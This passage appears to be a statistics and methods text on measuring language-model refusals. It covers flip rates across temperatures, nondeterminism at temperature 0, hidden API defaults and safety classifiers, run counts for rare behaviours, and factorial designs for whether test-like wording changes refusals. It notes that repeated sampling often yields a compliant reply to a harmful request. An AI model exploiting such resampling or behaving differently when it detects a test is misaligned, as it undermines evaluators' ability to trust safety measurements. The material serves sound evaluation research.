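### Refusals at four temperatures

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) measured how often a model's decision to refuse a request changes between runs. Four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters answered 876 harmful requests from AdvBench and HarmBench. Each model answered every request 20 times, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures. A seed is the number that starts the software's random draws, so changing it produces a new sample. Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled each of the 70,080 replies as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance.

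The table gives the flip rate, which here is the percentage of requests whose replies did not all get the same label:

| Model | T = 0 | T = 0.3 | T = 0.7 | T = 1 | All 20 replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9 | 9.9 | 11.3 | 12.6 | 18.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1 | 12.7 | 17.2 | 23.6 | 27.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2 | 15.4 | 20.1 | 22.8 | 26.3 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0 | 17.6 | 18.6 | 18.4 | 27.7 |

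The average flip rate rose from 7.8% at temperature 0 to 19.4% at temperature 1, although Qwen 3 8B hardly changed above 0.3. The last column is higher partly because it covers more replies. If 10% of the replies to a request get an unusual label, a set of five replies will include both labels 41% of the time, and a set of 20 will include both 88% of the time. Flip rates from studies with different numbers of replies are therefore not comparable.

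In most flips, a few replies had a different label from the rest. On average, 97.7% of the replies to a request had the most common label for that request at temperature 0, compared with 94.2% at temperature 1. Using three labels also produces more flips than using two, safe and unsafe, would. Over all 20 replies, the average flip rate was 24.9% with three labels. It fell to 17.8% when Larsen counted partial compliance as compliance, and to 11.4% when Larsen counted it as refusal.

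The rate of full compliance did not follow the two-option formula. Compliance was rare, so the formula predicts that it would become more common as the temperature rises. Instead, the rate was lowest at temperature 1, at 3.0%, while Larsen's counts imply an average of about 6% over all temperatures. Larsen suggests that replies at high temperature may be less coherent and fail to engage with the request, but the study did not test this. If one condition is run at temperature 1 and another at a lower temperature, their rates could differ by several percentage points even if the prompts had no effect.

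Copyright requests were by far the least stable. Larsen sorted the requests into categories by keyword and called a request unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 replies had the same label. By this definition, 89.3% of the 112 copyright requests were unstable, compared with 22% of the hacking requests and none of the 15 about self-harm. The exact figures are doubtful, because they imply about 132 unstable requests in the copyright, hacking and misinformation categories alone, while the highest overall rate Larsen reports for any model implies only 125 in total. But a modest error would not remove such a large difference between categories. A set of prompts with many copyright requests would therefore give noisier results at the same temperature.

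Some of this instability comes from the judge. Zhang found that judge prompts disagreed mainly about copyright, and Larsen's judge sometimes labelled identical texts differently. At temperature 0, Qwen 2.5 7B produced the same text with all five seeds for 154 requests, but the judge gave mixed labels for 9 of them, which are included in the model's 81 flips. If the same proportion held for all 876 requests, judge error alone would produce about 51 flips. For Llama 3.1 8B, the judge gave mixed labels in only 1 of 643 such cases, so researchers have to check the judge separately for each model.

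The judge ran at its default temperature of 1, which probably contributed to these errors. A lower temperature would make its labels more repeatable, but not necessarily more accurate. Two different judges gave the same label to 89.1% of the replies from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Restricting the analysis to those replies reduced the flip rate from 26.8% to 17.5%. Larsen cautions that this may also remove real variation in the models' behaviour, because judges are most likely to disagree on borderline replies.

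Larsen concludes that one reply per request is enough at temperature 0, where a single reply from Llama matched the majority label of the five seeds 98.7% of the time. At temperature 1, a single reply matched 90.3% of the time, and using three replies raised this to 94.8%. These percentages are somewhat inflated because the majority label includes the replies being tested. They also measure agreement only with other replies at the same temperature. By Miller's argument, a single reply at temperature 0 can predict the model's behaviour at that temperature very well but still be a poor guide to how often it refuses at temperature 1.

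### Why temperature 0 is not deterministic

Greedy decoding often produces different texts from the same prompt, even though it involves no random draw. This happens because computers round numbers as they add them, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the result. For example, ordinary floating-point arithmetic gives 0 for (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ but 0.1 for 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰). When two tokens have almost equal logits, a tiny rounding difference can change which one is chosen, and every later token then depends on a different preceding text.

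*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, argues that the order of addition changes because servers process several users' requests together in a batch. The size of the batch affects how the software divides long sums between cores, and therefore how it rounds them. Users can't see or control how many other requests arrive at the same moment. The post argues that a common explanation, that the many cores of a graphics processor finish in an unpredictable order, is wrong for language models. Multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times on a graphics processor gives exactly the same result each time.

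Thinking Machines Lab sent Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0, with 1,000 tokens per reply. The model produced 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All of the replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 replies went on to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

The company then replaced the relevant parts of the software with versions that add numbers in the same order for every batch size, and all 1,000 replies were identical. This is strong evidence for the batch explanation. The new versions were slower: in a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 short replies took 42 seconds instead of 26, even after the company had improved the slowest part. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a similar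 option for SGLang, another program for running models.

Replies can differ in wording without differing in behaviour. How a reply describes Feynman's birthplace, for example, rarely matters to a study of refusals. In Larsen's tests at temperature 0, the text of Qwen 2.5 7B's replies varied for 82% of the requests, but their labels varied for only 9%. Short replies are also less likely to diverge than long ones, because rounding has fewer chances to change a token.

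Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, measured how much token probabilities vary between repeated runs. They tested ten exam questions on four models and four kinds of processor, running each question 50 times in each setting, in batches of 2 to 16 with other prompts. For about 90% of the token probabilities they recorded, the highest and lowest values over the 50 runs differed by less than 0.01%. The variation was much larger for probabilities between about 0.1 and 0.9.

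Softmax explains the pattern, because the same change in a logit moves a probability near 50% more than one near 0% or 100%. Fu and colleagues found that the logits varied by about the same amount at every probability level. With two options, adding 0.1 to one logit raises a probability of 50% to 52.5%, but a probability of 99% only to 99.1%. The variation in logits grew with batch size and was similar for all the models, including four Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 12 billion parameters. Two models can still differ in how often their text changes, because one may have more close choices between tokens or write longer replies.

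Fu and colleagues conclude that these rounding effects also matter above temperature 0. The effects do change the probabilities there, but they probably add little to the uncertainty of a measured rate. If a refusal probability moves randomly between 49% and 51%, randomly sampling each reply adds much more variation, and the small movements mostly cancel over many replies. At temperature 0, the same movement could turn a refusal into compliance.

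Rounding differences are mostly noise, since there is no obvious reason for them to favour refusals. They could become a confound if a researcher ran one condition at a quiet time and the other when the server was busy. Alternating requests from the two conditions is a simple precaution against this and against changes to the model during the study.

### When the temperature cannot be set

Some recent models do not let users change the temperature. According to Anthropic's migration guide, Claude Opus 4.7 and later models, including Claude Opus 5, return an error if a request sets temperature, top_p or top_k to a non-default value, as does Claude Sonnet 5. The top_p and top_k settings exclude improbable tokens from the draw. Anthropic adds that temperature 0 never guaranteed identical outputs on its earlier models. Requests that set any of these three settings can also fail on Claude Haiku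 5.5, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*.

OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to models from many companies, ignores the temperature setting for Claude Opus 4.7 instead of returning an error. A researcher could therefore report temperature 0 for a model that ran at its default. Sending one prompt repeatedly, both with no temperature set and at temperature 0, can help reveal this. If the replies vary just as much at temperature 0, the software is probably ignoring the setting.

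The best substitute for a fixed low temperature is to leave temperature unset in every condition and ask each prompt several times. This follows Miller's advice for long replies and measures the behaviour that users get at the default setting. However, the researcher can no longer check whether a result holds at other temperatures. Repeating the study on an open model only partly replaces that check, because temperature affects models differently, as the extraversion scores of GPT-4 and GPT-4o showed.

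If an earlier study ran a model at temperature 0 and a new study has to run that model's successor at its default temperature, any difference in results could come from the model or the temperature. Rerunning the older model at the successor's default, instead of reusing the old results, removes this confound if the older model is still available.

Anthropic adds a watermark, a hidden statistical mark, to text from Claude Sonnet 4.6, but text generated at a non-default temperature may not carry it. A comparison of two temperatures on that model may therefore also be a comparison of watermarked and unwatermarked text. It is not known whether this affects refusals or other behaviour.

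### Reasoning effort and other defaults

For models that reason before they answer, the effort setting, which controls how much the model thinks, can be a hidden confound, just as temperature can. Many requests leave it out. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5*, a reference page for that model, gives the default as high for Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1, and as medium for Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5. A researcher who runs the same code on Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 without setting the effort therefore compares them at different effort levels.

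Even with both models set to high effort, the amount of reasoning may still differ. According to Anthropic, Opus 5.5 tends to think more per turn than Opus 5 at the same effort level, especially at the two highest levels. Matching the number of reasoning tokens would be a mistake if the study is meant to measure how the models differ in normal use, because the extra thinking is part of that difference. Reporting token counts and results at several effort levels lets readers see how much the conclusion depends on how the models were matched.

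The default setting for thinking can also differ between models. A request that doesn't mention thinking runs without it on Claude Opus 4.8 and with it on Claude Opus 5. Researchers can turn thinking off on Opus 5 at high effort or below, but not on Opus 5.5, so they can't compare those two models with thinking off. The new default can also cut replies short, because Anthropic counts thinking towards the limit on output length. A limit that was generous for Opus 4.8 might leave Opus 5 with too few tokens to finish its answer. A scoring rule could then record the missing answer as an error or a refusal.

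Intermediaries can also change these settings. OpenRouter ignored one way of specifying effort on Claude 4.6 and newer models until June 22, 2026, and has passed it on since then. The same code could therefore have run the same model at different effort levels before and after that date. A researcher who collected one condition in May and the other in July could have a confound that doesn't appear in the code.

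In refusal studies, differences between models can also come from safety classifiers that run alongside them. Opus 5 has one for cybersecurity, and Opus 5.5 has a second for biology. A rise in refusals of biology questions between the two models could therefore come from the new classifier rather than from a change in how the model itself responds. Anthropic's software marks classifier refusals with their own code, so researchers can count them separately from refusals that the model writes.

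### How many runs a rare behaviour needs

If a behaviour occurs with probability p in each independent run, the chance that it never appears in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a behaviour with a probability of 5%, ten runs will miss it 0.95¹⁰ = 60% of the time. Solving 0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05 gives the number of runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, which is 59. The figures for other probabilities are:

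| Probability per run | Chance of missing it in 10 runs | Runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 299 |
| 5% | 60% | 59 |
| 10% | 35% | 29 |
| 30% | 3% | 9 |

A behaviour that never appears in ten runs could still be fairly common. The 95% upper limit on its probability is 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or about 26%. After 59 runs without it, the limit falls to 5%.

Small numbers of runs are especially misleading in comparisons. Suppose a behaviour has a probability of 5% in both conditions, and a researcher runs each condition ten times. The behaviour has about a 40% chance of appearing at least once in each condition, so the chance that it appears in only one of them is 2 × 0.60 × 0.40, or 48%, even though the conditions don't differ. Comparing two rates also takes far more runs than seeing a behaviour once. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 5% and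 10% at the usual significance level, a researcher needs about 430 independent runs per condition.

Lowering the temperature makes a rare behaviour harder to find. By the two-option formula, a probability of 5% at temperature 1 becomes 0.28% at 0.5, so a researcher needs about 1,080 runs instead of 59 for a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once. Under greedy decoding, it might never appear however often the researcher repeats the prompt, unless the two options are so nearly tied that rounding differences could change which one is chosen.

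In Larsen's data, at least one of the 20 replies complied fully in 454 of the 3,504 combinations of model and request. For those combinations, a user would typically have needed about two attempts to get a compliant reply. But this figure can leave out requests on which compliance is rarer. If a model complies with a request 1% of the time, there is an 82% chance that none of 20 replies will comply, which would make the request look completely safe.

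Repeating a few prompts many times does not replace a larger set of prompts. In Miller's first example, one answer to each of 600 questions gives a standard error of 2.0 points. Ten answers to each of 60 questions require the same number of replies but give a standard error of 4.1 points. Treating those ten answers per question as independent would wrongly give 2.0 points again. Miller therefore recommends averaging the answers to each question first and calculating the standard error from those averages. Repetition is more useful when new prompts take a lot of work to write, or when the researcher needs to know how often a model misbehaves in one particular situation.

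## Designs that control several variables at once

In the invented study, the test prompts differ from the ordinary prompts in length, domain, conversation position and sampling temperature, as well as in wording. Matching only one of these four variables would leave the other three as confounds.

### Solving the invented study

Suppose that the effects on refusals simply add up, and that the model refuses 20% of short coding prompts worded as ordinary use at turn one and temperature 1. Each departure from that starting point then changes the refusal rate by a fixed number of percentage points:

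| | Prompts worded as tests | Prompts worded as ordinary use |
|---|---|---|
| Starting rate | 20 | 20 |
| Test wording | +3 | |
| Chemistry | +20 | |
| Long prompt | | −6 |
| Turn six | | −5 |
| Temperature 0 | +2 | |
| Refusal rate | 45% | 9% |

Only 3 of the 36 points come from the wording. If the researcher used coding prompts in both conditions, the largest confound would disappear, but a 16-point gap would remain, with 13 of those points due to the other confounds.

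The two refusal rates alone can't reveal this, so the researcher needs data from other combinations of the five variables.

### Five ways to control the other variables

The table shows what the researcher would find with each method, ignoring sampling noise:

| Method | Tests | Ordinary use | What the difference measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold constant (short coding prompts, turn one, temperature 1) | 23% | 20% | Effect of wording in that one combination |
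| Randomise all four variables | 28.5% | 25.5% | Average effect over the settings used |
| Balance the order only | 42.5% | 11.5% | Wording plus length, domain and temperature |
| Cross all five variables | 28.5% | 25.5% | Average effect, and the effect at each setting |
| Adjust the original data afterwards | – | – | No estimate is possible |

Holding the other variables constant isolates the effect of wording, but the result comes from a single combination of those variables and may not hold for others. Suppose that test wording raised refusals by 6 points in chemistry and had no effect in coding. A researcher who tested only one of these domains would measure the effect there correctly but miss the difference between the two.

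In a randomised design, the software draws the length, domain, position and temperature at random for each reply, without regard to the wording. The conditions then differ in these variables only by chance. With 200 replies per condition, the shares of chemistry prompts would typically differ by about 5 percentage points, which would change the difference in refusal rates by 1 point. The standard error already includes this noise. Randomisation also balances properties of the prompts that the researcher never thought of. But it can't separate the effect of the wording from the effect of anything that always accompanies it. If announcing a test takes 40 extra tokens, every prompt in that condition contains them.

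Balancing the order means placing each condition in each position equally often. It matters most when a model sees several items in one prompt. In a pilot for *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026), models compared pairs of responses to political questions and chose the response labelled B about 81% of the time. Messing then balanced the positions in the full experiment and included position in the analysis. The models still chose B 66% of the time, but balancing gave each response the favoured position equally often.

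Balancing the order of questions does not cancel carry-over, in which one question changes the answer to a later one. Suppose each conversation contains one test question and one ordinary question, in balanced order, and a test question raises the refusal rate on the question after it by 4 points. Half of the ordinary questions follow a test question, so their average refusal rate rises by 2 points, and the estimated effect of test wording falls from 3 points to 1. Starting a new conversation for each question, as Temkit recommends, avoids this.

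Adjusting afterwards by regression requires the conditions to overlap, as it did for length alone. They do not overlap in the invented study, where every test prompt is a short chemistry prompt at turn one and temperature 0, and every ordinary prompt has the opposite settings. Infinitely many sets of coefficients therefore fit the data equally well. Adjustment also works only for variables the researcher recorded and modelled correctly.

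### A crossed design with 32 cells

A crossed design runs every combination of the variables. With two settings each for wording, prompt length, domain, conversation position and temperature, there are 2⁵ = 32 combinations, called cells. The 16 cells with test wording have the same mix of the other four variables as the 16 without it.

With 100 independent replies per cell, there are 1,600 replies for each wording. The average refusal rate is 27%, so the standard error of the difference is

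√(2 × 0.27 × 0.73 / 1,600) = 0.016

or about 1.6 percentage points. A true effect of 3 points would then reach significance a little less than half the time. An 80% chance of detecting it takes about 6,900 replies in total, or 215 per cell.

The same 3,200 replies also measure the effects of length, domain, position and temperature with about the same precision, because each variable splits them in half. To get similar precision by changing one variable at a time, the researcher would need 1,600 replies at the starting combination and another 1,600 for each of the five changes, or 9,600 in total.

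The replies also have to be independent, which is difficult in the 16 cells that run at temperature 0. In Larsen's tests, repeated replies to the same request at that setting nearly always got the same label, so 100 replies to one prompt would provide little more information than one reply. These cells therefore need many different prompts. Crossing length with position also takes planning, because a prompt at turn six comes with a history. In the short condition, the five earlier turns have to be very brief, and in the long condition, a prompt at turn one needs extra text to make up for the missing history.

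If writing prompts for 32 cells is too much work, the researcher can run half of them, for example the 16 in which an even number of the five variables have their second setting. Each wording still appears equally often with every combination of settings of any two other variables. The estimates of the main effects are then not mixed with interactions between two variables, although the researcher has to assume that more complicated interactions are negligible. This reduces the number of cells but not the number of replies needed for a given precision.

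### How interactions change the answer

In the example where test wording adds 6 points in chemistry and nothing in coding, the crossed design would again give an average effect of 3 points, but it would also show that the effect is not 3 points in either domain.

Interactions are harder to measure than average effects. With 3,200 replies, the standard error is about 2.2 points for the effect within each domain and about 3.1 points for the difference between the two effects. The second figure is twice the standard error of the average effect, so detecting a 3-point interaction takes about 27,500 replies, four times as many as detecting a 3-point average effect.

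Helzner (2026), in *2×2 Factorial Synthesis*, used a small crossed design to untangle a real confound. An earlier experiment had estimated how reliably GPT-4o chose the option with the highest expected utility when it sorted insurance claims, and found that this sensitivity fell as the temperature rose. A second experiment did not reproduce the result, but it had changed both the model (to Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and the task (to gambles with partly unknown odds). Helzner ran the two missing combinations. The table gives the estimated change in sensitivity per unit of temperature, with 90% intervals:

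| | Insurance claims | Gambles |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −30.8 (−65.5 to −8.3) | −48.0 (−90.2 to −12.5) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | −3.6 (−53.6 to 38.5) | −18.8 (−65.3 to 24.5) |

GPT-4o's sensitivity fell on both tasks, while Claude's did not clearly fall on either, so Helzner concludes that the model matters more than the task. The direct comparison between the models is less certain, since the probability that GPT-4o's decline is steeper than Claude's is about 0.8 on each task.

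Changing the task made the slope steeper by about the same amount for both models, but Helzner does not claim that the effects of task and model are additive, because the interaction was estimated too imprecisely. The estimate was −1.8, with an interval from −87.8 to 79.0, which is compatible with no interaction or with one larger than any slope in the table.

The design also confounded model with temperature range, because the temperatures went up to 1.5 for GPT-4o but only to 1 for Claude. Helzner recalculated GPT-4o's slopes without the highest temperature and concluded that the different ranges do not explain the result. That conclusion is reasonable for the insurance claims, but for the gambles, the probability that GPT-4o's sensitivity declines at all fell from 0.98 to 0.77, about the same as Claude's. The published code also makes the recalculated slopes a third too steep, because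 it divides a covariance computed with n − 1 by a variance computed with n. Even identical ranges would not make the settings fully equivalent, since the same temperature can produce different amounts of randomness in different models.

### What pairing saves and repetition costs

The estimate of 6,900 replies assumes that the two conditions use different prompts. If the researcher instead writes each request in both wordings, differences between requests cancel. Suppose refusal probabilities vary between requests with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points. In Miller's notation, the total variance of about 0.197 then consists of 0.09 between prompts (B) and 0.107 within prompts (W). Pairing removes B from the comparison, which reduces the replies needed by 46%, to about 3,700.

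This calculation assumes that the wording has the same effect on every request. If the effect varies between requests with a standard deviation of S, the variance of the estimated average effect is

Var = S²/n + 2W/(nm)

where n is the number of requests and m is the number of replies to each version. As in Miller's formula, more replies to the same request reduce only the second term. With S equal to 10 points, the standard errors are:

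| Requests | Replies per version | Total replies | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | 1 | 3,200 | 1.2 points |
| 200 | 8 | 3,200 | 1.4 points |
| 40 | 40 | 3,200 | 2.0 points |
| 40 | unlimited | unlimited | 1.6 points |

To have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point effect, the researcher needs a standard error of at most about 1.07 points. A set of 40 requests can't achieve this, however many times each is repeated. The researcher needs at least 88 requests, and more if the number of replies is limited.

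### A mixed-effects model for refusals

A mixed-effects model, like the one Cabrera and colleagues used for problem length, can combine all of these variables in one analysis. Its fixed effects are those of particular settings, and its random effects describe variation among requests. For the invented study, it could be

ln(pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ)) = β₀ + β₁C + β₂L + β₃D + β₄P + β₅T + β₆(C × D) + uᵢ + vᵢC

Here pᵢ is the probability that the model refuses request i under the given settings, and the left-hand side is its log-odds. Using log-odds keeps every predicted probability between 0 and 1. The terms on the right are:

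- β₀ is the log-odds of refusal for a typical request at the starting combination (a short coding prompt worded as ordinary use, at turn one and temperature 1).
- C is the condition, with 1 for test wording and 0 for ordinary wording. β₁ is the effect of test wording in coding.
- L is 1 for a long prompt, D is 1 for chemistry, P is 1 for turn six and T is 1 for temperature 0. The coefficients β₂ to β₅ are the effects of these settings. Because of the interaction term, β₃ is the effect of chemistry under ordinary wording.
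- C × D is 1 only for chemistry prompts worded as tests. β₆ is the interaction, so the effect of test wording in chemistry is β₁ + β₆.
- uᵢ is the random effect of request i on refusals, for example because it is more sensitive than other requests in its domain.
- vᵢ is the amount by which the effect of test wording on request i differs from the average.

The analysis estimates how much uᵢ and vᵢ vary, usually by assuming that each follows a normal distribution with a mean of zero. The formula has no separate error term because it gives a probability, and each reply is a random draw from it. The random effects also account for the similarity between replies to the same request.

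Leaving out vᵢ makes the results look too precise. With 40 requests and 40 replies per version, the standard error would appear to be about 1.2 points instead of 2.0. The researcher can estimate vᵢ only if the same requests appear in both wordings.

An effect that is constant in log-odds varies in percentage points with the baseline rate. If test wording raises a refusal rate from 20% to 23%, the same change in log-odds raises a 42% rate to 46.4% and a 9% rate to 10.6%. A regression without an interaction term can therefore predict different percentage-point effects in chemistry and coding, so researchers should also report the predicted refusal rates for each domain.

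### The fixed-effect fallacy

A study with thousands of replies can still have too few prompts. Ball, Chen and Herley (2024), in *Can We Count on LLMs?*, explain why with a thought experiment that the psychologist Herbert Clark took from Edmund Coleman. Suppose people are equally good at some task with nouns and with verbs. One experimenter draws a few nouns and verbs at random, tests many people on them and finds that nouns are significantly easier. Another draws different words and finds that verbs are significantly easier. Both results may be correct for the words tested, but neither holds for nouns and verbs in general. The experimenters commit the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy by treating a random sample of words as the whole population.

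The invented study would have the same problem if the researcher used 20 test prompts and 20 different ordinary prompts, with 80 replies to each. Treating the 3,200 replies as independent gives a standard error of 1.6 points. But if refusal probabilities vary between prompts with a standard deviation of 30 points, the true standard error is about 9.6 points. Even if test wording had no effect, about three quarters of such studies would report a significant difference, split evenly between the two directions.

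Ball and colleagues tested whether such details matter to GPT-4. They gave it lists of two words in random order and asked how often one of them appeared, with 500 trials per condition at a temperature of 0.7. In the original version, the question came first and the words were "mango" and "peach", each with a 50% chance of appearing at any place in the list. They then changed one detail at a time. The table shows the percentage of correct answers:

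| List length | Original | List before question | Different words | Mango 70% likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 89.0 | 96.6 | 91.2 | 70.2 |
| 20 | 48.2 | 76.2 | 29.6 | 30.8 |
| 30 | 12.4 | 43.6 | 7.4 | 19.0 |
| 40 | 12.6 | 21.0 | 7.6 | 17.6 |

GPT-4 originally scored 48.2% on counting with lists of 20 words, and the usual formula gives a margin of error of about 4.4 points. Putting the list before the question raised the score by 28 points, and replacing the fruit names with "airedale" and "aspidistra" lowered it by almost 19. The usual margin accounts only for the random choice of lists, so it is a lower bound on the uncertainty of any claim about how well GPT-4 counts.

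A single correction can't fix these scores either, because the details interact. Making mangoes more common lowered accuracy on lists of 20 words but raised it on lists of 30. In a separate experiment with 21 numbers, attaching a person's name to each number raised GPT-4's accuracy at finding the median from 36% to 66% but lowered its accuracy at sorting the list from 88% to 15%.

GPT-4 is an old model, and Ball and colleagues did not ask it to write out its reasoning, so newer models may count far better. They also chose tasks in which every item in the list matters, which may be especially hard for language models. But the statistical argument does not depend on GPT-4's scores. A researcher who wants to generalise about test wordings has to sample several of them, just as generalising about nouns requires sampling many nouns. Suppose that refusal rates across equivalent wordings have a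 standard deviation of 5 points. With one wording per condition, this variation alone gives the difference between two conditions a standard error of 7 points, regardless of the number of replies. With ten wordings per condition, it falls to 2.2 points.

Some published benchmarks report uncertainty intervals that leave out sources of variation. Terminal-Bench 2.0 tests models on 89 command-line tasks, and the intervals on its leaderboard count only the variation between reruns of the same tasks. In Messing's analysis, these intervals separate 4 of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models. Once Messing included variation between tasks and between harnesses (the software that supplies a model's tools and instructions), the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs.

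### Dividing measurement error among its sources

Messing uses a mixed-effects model to estimate how much each part of a study adds to the uncertainty of an average score. The method comes from generalizability theory, which psychologists developed for tests scored by human raters. Leaving out the terms for temperature and repeated scoring, the variance of the average is

Var = σ²ᵢ/N + σ²ₚ/V + σ²ⱼ/M + σ²ᵢₚ/(NV) + σ²ᵢⱼ/(NM) + σ²ₚⱼ/(VM) + σ²ₑ/(NVM)

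N is the number of items, V the number of prompt wordings and M the number of judge models. The first three terms are the variances between items (i), wordings (p) and judges (j). The next three are the variances of their interactions, and the last is the remaining error. Adding items reduces only the terms with N in the denominator.

Messing applied this to AILuminate, a safety benchmark. The items were 141 replies from four models, and three judge models rated each reply as safe or unsafe using five wordings of the instructions. These are the main sources of variance in the average safety rating:

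| Source | Share of variance | Do more items reduce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of judge | 43.8% | No |
| Differences between items within a hazard category | 20.8% | Yes |
| Interaction of item and judge | 16.7% | Yes |
| Interaction of wording and judge | 12.4% | No |
| Wording of the instructions | under 0.5% | No |
| Temperature | negligible | No |

The two large sources of variance that do not depend on the number of items make up 56% of the total, so even an unlimited number of items would reduce the standard error by no more than a quarter. Using three judges and three wordings instead of one of each cut the projected standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Going to five wordings and eight repetitions reduced it by only another 5%, at 120 times the original cost.

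Wording and temperature may affect refusals more than their small shares indicate, because Messing kept the replies fixed and varied only the judges' instructions and temperature. Larsen's results show that the temperature of the model under test can matter considerably. The effect of wording also depended on the judge, with their interaction accounting for 12.4%. Rewording the instructions may make one judge stricter and another more lenient, with little change on average. This could help explain why Zhang, who used a single judge model, found large effects of wording.

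The share of variance from the choice of judge applies to an absolute score, such as a model's overall safety rating. In a comparison of two conditions, the judge's strictness cancels out unless it differs between them. Messing's statistical model does not include an interaction between the judge and the model under test, so these figures do not show how much a judge's strictness varies between tested models. The figures come from only three judges, although the three judge-related terms still accounted for 68% to 83% of the variance when any one judge was dropped.

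When a study's intervals don't account for the choice of judge and wording, collecting more data can make them less reliable. Messing simulated this with comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two replies. The simulation used one judge's ratings with one wording to estimate the average result over three judges and five wordings. The 95% intervals contained that average about as often as they should with 100 comparisons, but only 78% of the time with 2,000. The extra comparisons had narrowed the intervals around the result for that one judge and wording rather than around the average.

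In other cases, the right remedy is more items. On MMLU, where an answer key replaces the judges, differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance and the terms involving prompt wording for only 2.7%. However, Messing had excluded a fifth wording, which did not tell the model to answer with a letter, because many replies to it were cut off. Including it and counting the cut-off replies as wrong would have raised the share for wording to 70%. How the error divides therefore depends on which wordings the researcher accepts as equivalent. Messing recommends a small crossed pilot study to find the largest source of error before deciding what to add.

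### Length, context and temperature in a study of meetings

Khan, D'Souza and colleagues (2026), in *Human and LLM Facilitation in Collaborative Design Meetings*, checked three possible confounds in one study. They took 199 remarks that project managers made to guide role-played meetings about the design of a remote control. For each remark, they gave Llama 3.1 8B up to 180 words of the preceding conversation and asked it to write the next remark. Pairing each human remark with the model's remark in the same context prevents differences between meetings from confounding the comparison.

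The model's remarks were longer, at an average of 38.5 words compared with 23.5. Khan and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis on 73 pairs of similar length. The table gives the effect size r, which is the test statistic Z divided by the square root of the number of pairs:

| Measure | Higher for | All 199 pairs | 73 pairs of similar length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change of topic from the preceding conversation | Model | 0.703 | 0.712 |
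| Distance in meaning from the preceding conversation | Humans | 0.644 | 0.514 |
| Words typical of the design phase | Model | 0.382 | 0.487 |
| Varied, long or specific words | Model | 0.288 | 0.807 |
| Hedging and empathy words | Humans | 0.203 | 0.231 |

The p-value for the difference in hedging and empathy words rose from 0.004 to 0.048, above the study's threshold of 0.01. It rose because the matched sample was much smaller. With 199 pairs, an effect size of 0.231 would have had a p-value of about 0.001. Length is not a good explanation, because the effect size went up slightly.

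Matching nearly tripled the effect size for the use of varied, long or specific words. This suggests that length hid part of the difference, although Khan and colleagues conclude that length accounts for much of the difference. One part of the measure is the share of different words in a remark, which tends to fall as a text gets longer, so the model's longer remarks would have lowered its score.

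The matching was also loose enough to pair a human remark of 26 words with a model's remark of 38, so some difference in length remained. Human remarks much shorter than that had no match, which means the 73 pairs overrepresent managers' longer remarks.

Khan and colleagues checked temperature by having the model write remarks at 0.3, 0.7 and 1 for every context. None of the five measures changed significantly, although the p-values for two of them were close to 0.06 before correction for multiple tests. A mixed-effects model with context as a random effect gave differences in the same direction as the paired tests, but it did not fully account for many remarks coming from the same meetings.

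Khan and colleagues checked length and temperature separately instead of crossing them. The length-matched comparison used only replies sampled at temperature 0.7, so it does not show whether its results would hold at 0.3 or 1. The study also used one small model with one main prompt, so its results can't show how language models in general guide meetings.
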